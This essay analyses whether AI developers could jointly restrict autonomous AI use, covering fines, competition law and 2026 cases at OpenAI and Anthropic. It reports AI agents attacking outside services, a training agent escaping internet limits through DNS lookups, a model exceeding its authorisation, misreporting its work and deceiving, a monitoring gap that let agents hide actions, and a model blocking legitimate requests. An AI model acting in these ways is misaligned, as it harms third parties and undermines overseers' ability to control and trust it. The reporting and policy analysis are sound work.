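*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes deals in which labs share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and verify each other's compliance without a third-party arbiter. When there are only a few labs, each can more easily find partners and spot violations, though every deal still costs money to arrange and check. Sharing technology could also reduce the advantage of cheating if rivals could quickly match what the defector sold.

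### Fines and binding law

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't ban autonomous use. An agent that repairs software overnight, for example, doesn't necessarily break either rule. Legislators would have to make the joint restriction a legal duty before the fine could enforce it.

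Even then, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be small compared with the revenue at stake. A lone defector that earns 150 a month has an annual turnover of 1,800, so its largest fine would be 54. It earns 90 a month more than a developer that restricts, so it would recover the fine in 18 days.

A fine F, which the defector pays when the others notice the breach, changes the condition to:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P + (1 − d) × F)

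A fine of 54 raises the longest tolerable delay in the original example from about 22 months to 23 at d = 0.99, and from about four months to five at d = 0.95. If the developer valued the danger at only 30, the fine F would have to be at least 1,000 at d = 0.99, which is more than half a year's turnover, even if the others noticed the breach at once.

An order to stop selling could matter more than the fine. The Act also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a quarter of the defector's revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost it 37.5 a month, and the total would exceed the one-time fine within seven weeks.

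A binding law could also stop the defector while the other developers kept their restrictions, so they would no longer have to deter defection by threatening to bring back the danger. It could cover developers that had never joined the agreement. But it would apply only where a government could enforce it, and it couldn't remove open-weight models that customers had already downloaded.

Gan contrasts such a rule with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Even with penalties, it would not change how much each company gains from developing AI quickly.

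### The agreement itself may be illegal

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. If developers jointly refused to allow autonomous use, they would be withholding a service that customers want, and their sincere worry about safety wouldn't automatically excuse the agreement.

Gan notes that the US Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks standards for safety and the pace of research are different from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that his model proves an exemption would be harmless. A restriction on autonomous use is harder to classify, because the developers could describe it as a safety standard while a customer who could no longer buy overnight repairs could call it a limit on output.

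EU law allows agreements that restrict competition if they bring improvements that also benefit consumers, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in place. A narrow restriction backed by good evidence of danger would be more likely to meet this test than a blanket refusal. Payments from one developer to another would look especially suspicious, because a cartel might also pay a rival to stay out of a market.

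Instead of making an agreement, each developer could announce its own restriction and hope that the others followed. *Position* (2026), a paper about collusion between AI agents, explains that the law generally tolerates parallel behavior by rivals when nobody can prove an agreement. It argues that this tolerance rests on the assumption that people find unspoken coordination difficult and unstable. Restrictions kept legal in this way could be just as unstable, because developers couldn't safely discuss what counted as a breach, arrange inspections or promise compensation.

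Penalties could also give a developer a reason to break the restriction. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, compared with up to 3% for breaking the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If the restriction were an illegal agreement, its members couldn't enforce it in court, and a developer that reported the others might escape a fine under the Commission's leniency policy. A law that imposed the restriction would avoid this problem, because each developer would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

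## Have AI companies kept restrictions that cost them money?

In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled the release of a new model because of safety concerns. Anthropic paused some of its training for the same reason, and it lost military business because it wouldn't allow fully autonomous weapons, which it considered unsafe. These decisions give some idea of what a developer would do if it had promised to sell only models that refuse autonomous use.

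These cases suggest that companies will accept a short delay, even an expensive one, but none shows a company giving up a large and lasting source of revenue from ordinary customers. While OpenAI was stopping its own agents, Anthropic was making it easier for customers to leave their agents unattended. Each company also imposed its restrictions alone, so these cases are better evidence of willingness to bear a cost than of whether a joint restriction would hold.

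### OpenAI turns off its own agents

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI barred its most advanced models from any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. For those jobs, the restriction worked much like a blanket refusal of autonomous use, because it stopped harmless work along with dangerous work.

After the complete stop, OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first. By August 18, many jobs involving Astra, then its most capable unreleased model, were still waiting. OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful because it had just seen what its agents could do, yet it began making exemptions within weeks. It could also inspect every job itself, which a developer can't easily do with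 its customers' jobs.

OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amount. Much of the cost probably fell on future products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after the largest run restarted.

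OpenAI may also have had little choice. According to Fortune, its models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face, and the company faced public criticism and possible regulation. A developer under such pressure might pause even if it cared only about its own interests. The pressure would be weaker in a year without such incidents, but a joint restriction would still have to hold then.

OpenAI's announcement did not make the pause conditional on its rivals pausing too. Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside systems during tests, said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. A PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted Meta with OpenAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow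 down together, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta released its Muse agent that month.

### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and used address lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more.

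OpenAI's monitoring detected the unusual traffic after about 15 minutes, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. The company expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so the pause covered agents that were already trained as well as those still in training. iXBT reported that the pause applied to research models and internal experiments, and that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services kept running. Customers could still have an agent repair software overnight, but OpenAI's researchers could not use their most capable models this way.

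OpenAI said it would end the pause after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It resumed training and internal use on October 1. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the pause lasted 11 days, which means it counted from the day of the incident. The full pause may have been shorter, because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and later decided to stop the rest.

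Besides losing the 11 days, OpenAI abandoned training the model that had escaped, even though the training process had already penalised the behavior correctly. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company also used a vast amount of computing power to have other agents attack its training environments. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections after the July attack, for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

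OpenAI therefore now trains its frontier models without internet access, and plans to continue until it has adequate safeguards. This limit was the part of the restriction closest to the danger. It has already lasted longer than the pause, which stopped all the work, and it may cost more. But it restricts only what an agent can reach, so the agent can still work for hours without supervision.

OpenAI had also loosened controls on an earlier internal model, the one it had suspended access to after long runs revealed new kinds of failure. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI restored limited access with deliberately conservative controls, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks after access resumed. Loosening the controls may therefore have been sensible, but it also suggests that a strict restriction on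 autonomous use would face pressure from a developer's own staff as well as its customers.

A rival would have found it hard to check any of this. OpenAI set the conditions for ending the September pause and decided for itself when it had met them. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by October, when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

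### A cancelled release

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In internal tests, it tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it was more deceptive than the model it was meant to replace.

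These faults matter most when nobody is watching the agent. A programmer at her desk may notice that it has changed the wrong files, but someone who reads its report the next morning has to trust the report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of safety and alignment that "there's a trade-off", and said the model hadn't quite met the company's standard.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the research pauses that a developer will give up sales, because customers would have paid for the model within weeks. Even so, the cost was probably small, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship.

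Suppose, as an invented example, that a new flagship raises a developer's revenue by 3%. The longest possible delay then costs:

3% × 47 / 365 ≈ 0.4% of a year's revenue

In the previous section's example, a blanket refusal of autonomous use cost each developer 40% of its revenue for as long as the agreement lasted. Over a year, that is about a hundred times the estimated loss from the cancelled release. The real loss would be larger if customers had moved to a rival during those weeks and stayed, but it would have to be many times larger to be comparable.

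Cancelling the release may also have saved OpenAI money. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a defective product, and customers might have blamed OpenAI for any damage it caused. A built-in refusal of autonomous use would remove a feature that usually works and that customers want. A developer's willingness to withhold a faulty model is therefore weak evidence that it would accept such a refusal.

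OpenAI didn't otherwise slow its releases much. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, during the September pause, and that a spokesperson promised more models soon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for customers' hardest projects. OpenAI reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

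According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model was also the first OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests to address the risks. It sold the model through the Codex coding tool and the API, the two products customers are most likely to use for unattended work.

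### Promises that depend on competitors

The two companies' written policies make it easier for them to abandon a costly restriction if their rivals don't share it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises to apply as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

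OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

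OpenAI's clause resembles the threat that sustains an agreement in the repeated game, where developers drop a restriction after one of them breaks it. OpenAI has no reason to use the clause if its rivals behave well. Anthropic's condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, so a rival could release it from its pledge by catching up, even if that rival had kept all its own safety promises. Anthropic's version is therefore a worse model for a joint restriction, because it doesn't reward rivals for complying.

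A company can also be stricter than its policy requires. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer, after it had dropped the broader pledge, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals continued to sell capable agents. But a rival deciding whether to restrict its own models can't count on such voluntary restraint. It can't fully rely on the written policies either, because each company can rewrite its own. OpenAI was already doing so in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

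### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A restriction cost Anthropic more in early 2026, during a dispute with the US Defense Department over a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defense but argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough to control them.

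On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic therefore stood to lose much more than the contract itself.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied where the law or the department's own policy required human control, so the government could narrow the limit by changing that policy.

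Anthropic kept its terms and sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related supply-chain designation while it considered the case. In September, Anthropic nevertheless joined other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The dispute shows that a developer can keep a limit on autonomy under severe pressure, and that a rival may take the business almost immediately. Both findings are relevant to a joint restriction on autonomous use, but Anthropic's restriction was narrower. It ruled out two uses for one customer, and Anthropic continued to sell Claude for nearly everything else, including unattended software repairs. Anthropic also set the restriction by contract, so the case doesn't show how customers would react to a refusal trained into the model.

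The incentives also differed. A small firm whose overnight repairs stop can switch to another developer, but it can't order every federal agency to switch too. But Anthropic could expect sympathy from customers and staff who didn't want AI to kill people without human control. A developer that refused to rename files overnight would get little sympathy, and it would disappoint thousands of customers every day instead of one.

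### Calling for a slower pace while selling more autonomy

AI company staff argued in a letter in July that companies should slow down together, and Amodei argued the same in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the call.

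Anthropic committed to only the first of Amodei's proposals without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Admitting evaluators takes some privacy and staff time from a company, while slowing down alone could lose it customers. This fits the assurance game, in which companies want to stop only if they are sure that others will too. But companies may also support a costly measure in public because they don't expect it to happen. Evaluators would help distinguish these two explanations, since a company that intended to cheat would have a reason to keep them out.

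The White House accord that followed on September 29 set no limit on the pace of development.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was expanding auto mode, which lets Claude act without asking a person to approve each step. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans on August 14. Anthropic said this would make models built for long tasks "more practical to leave running for hours". On October 22, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. One customer, Garner Health, had already made it the default for all 550 employees.

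Large organizations got more time before the default applied to them. In August, Anthropic planned to extend it to Enterprise and API customers within about a month. By late October, it still did not apply to Enterprise customers, and Anthropic said it would email their administrators before the change. A company with many employees has more to lose from a bad default, and the delay gave its administrators a chance to object.

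Anthropic's essay and its product decisions are consistent. Amodei wrote about how fast companies develop more powerful models, while auto mode changes how people use existing ones. Anthropic also presents auto mode as a safety improvement, because its automatic check caught many more dangerous commands than the testers who approved actions by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

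Anthropic also uses the safety of unattended work to compete for customers. It commissioned tests from Trajectory Labs in which three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 hijacking attempts. None succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. Anthropic published the comparison but noted that OpenAI had already released a newer version of its check than the one tested, which could change the results. This competition can make agents safer, but it also gives each company a reason to believe that it can sell more autonomy responsibly. A company that believes this would be reluctant to join a blanket refusal of autonomous use, even if it wanted everyone to develop new models more slowly.

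### Are companies stricter with research than with products?

In these months, the limits on autonomous use mostly fell on the companies' own research, while customers gained more freedom to use agents.

| Period in 2026 | Limits on internal work | Changes for customers |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and delays its largest run | Anthropic makes auto mode the default on several plans |
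| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable research models | OpenAI adds GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| October | OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default in most of its apps |

Some of this difference has a good technical reason. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they can behave worse than the versions customers use. The July agents also had reduced refusals. A company could reasonably stop those agents and continue to sell others.

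Pausing research also has a less immediate commercial effect than restricting a product. Customers keep the product they already have during a pause, and the developer loses business only later, if a rival's next model is better. If a product refuses to do what customers ask, they can leave the same week. A developer can also end an internal pause whenever it likes, without having to win customers back.

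OpenAI's account is almost the reverse. Jain said the company wants development to be safe everywhere but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The cancelled release supports this, as do Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5, which blocked many legitimate requests about hacking and biology. Companies have restricted what they sell by withholding a model that misbehaved or by blocking dangerous subjects, but not by making a well-behaved model refuse to work alone.

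The research pauses are surprising, given how easily a developer can hide its own use of agents. OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of its research agents, but only for days or weeks, after public incidents, and on terms it could change. Under a joint restriction, companies would have to show the same restraint for months or years, and each would have to trust that its rivals' research agents were idle too.
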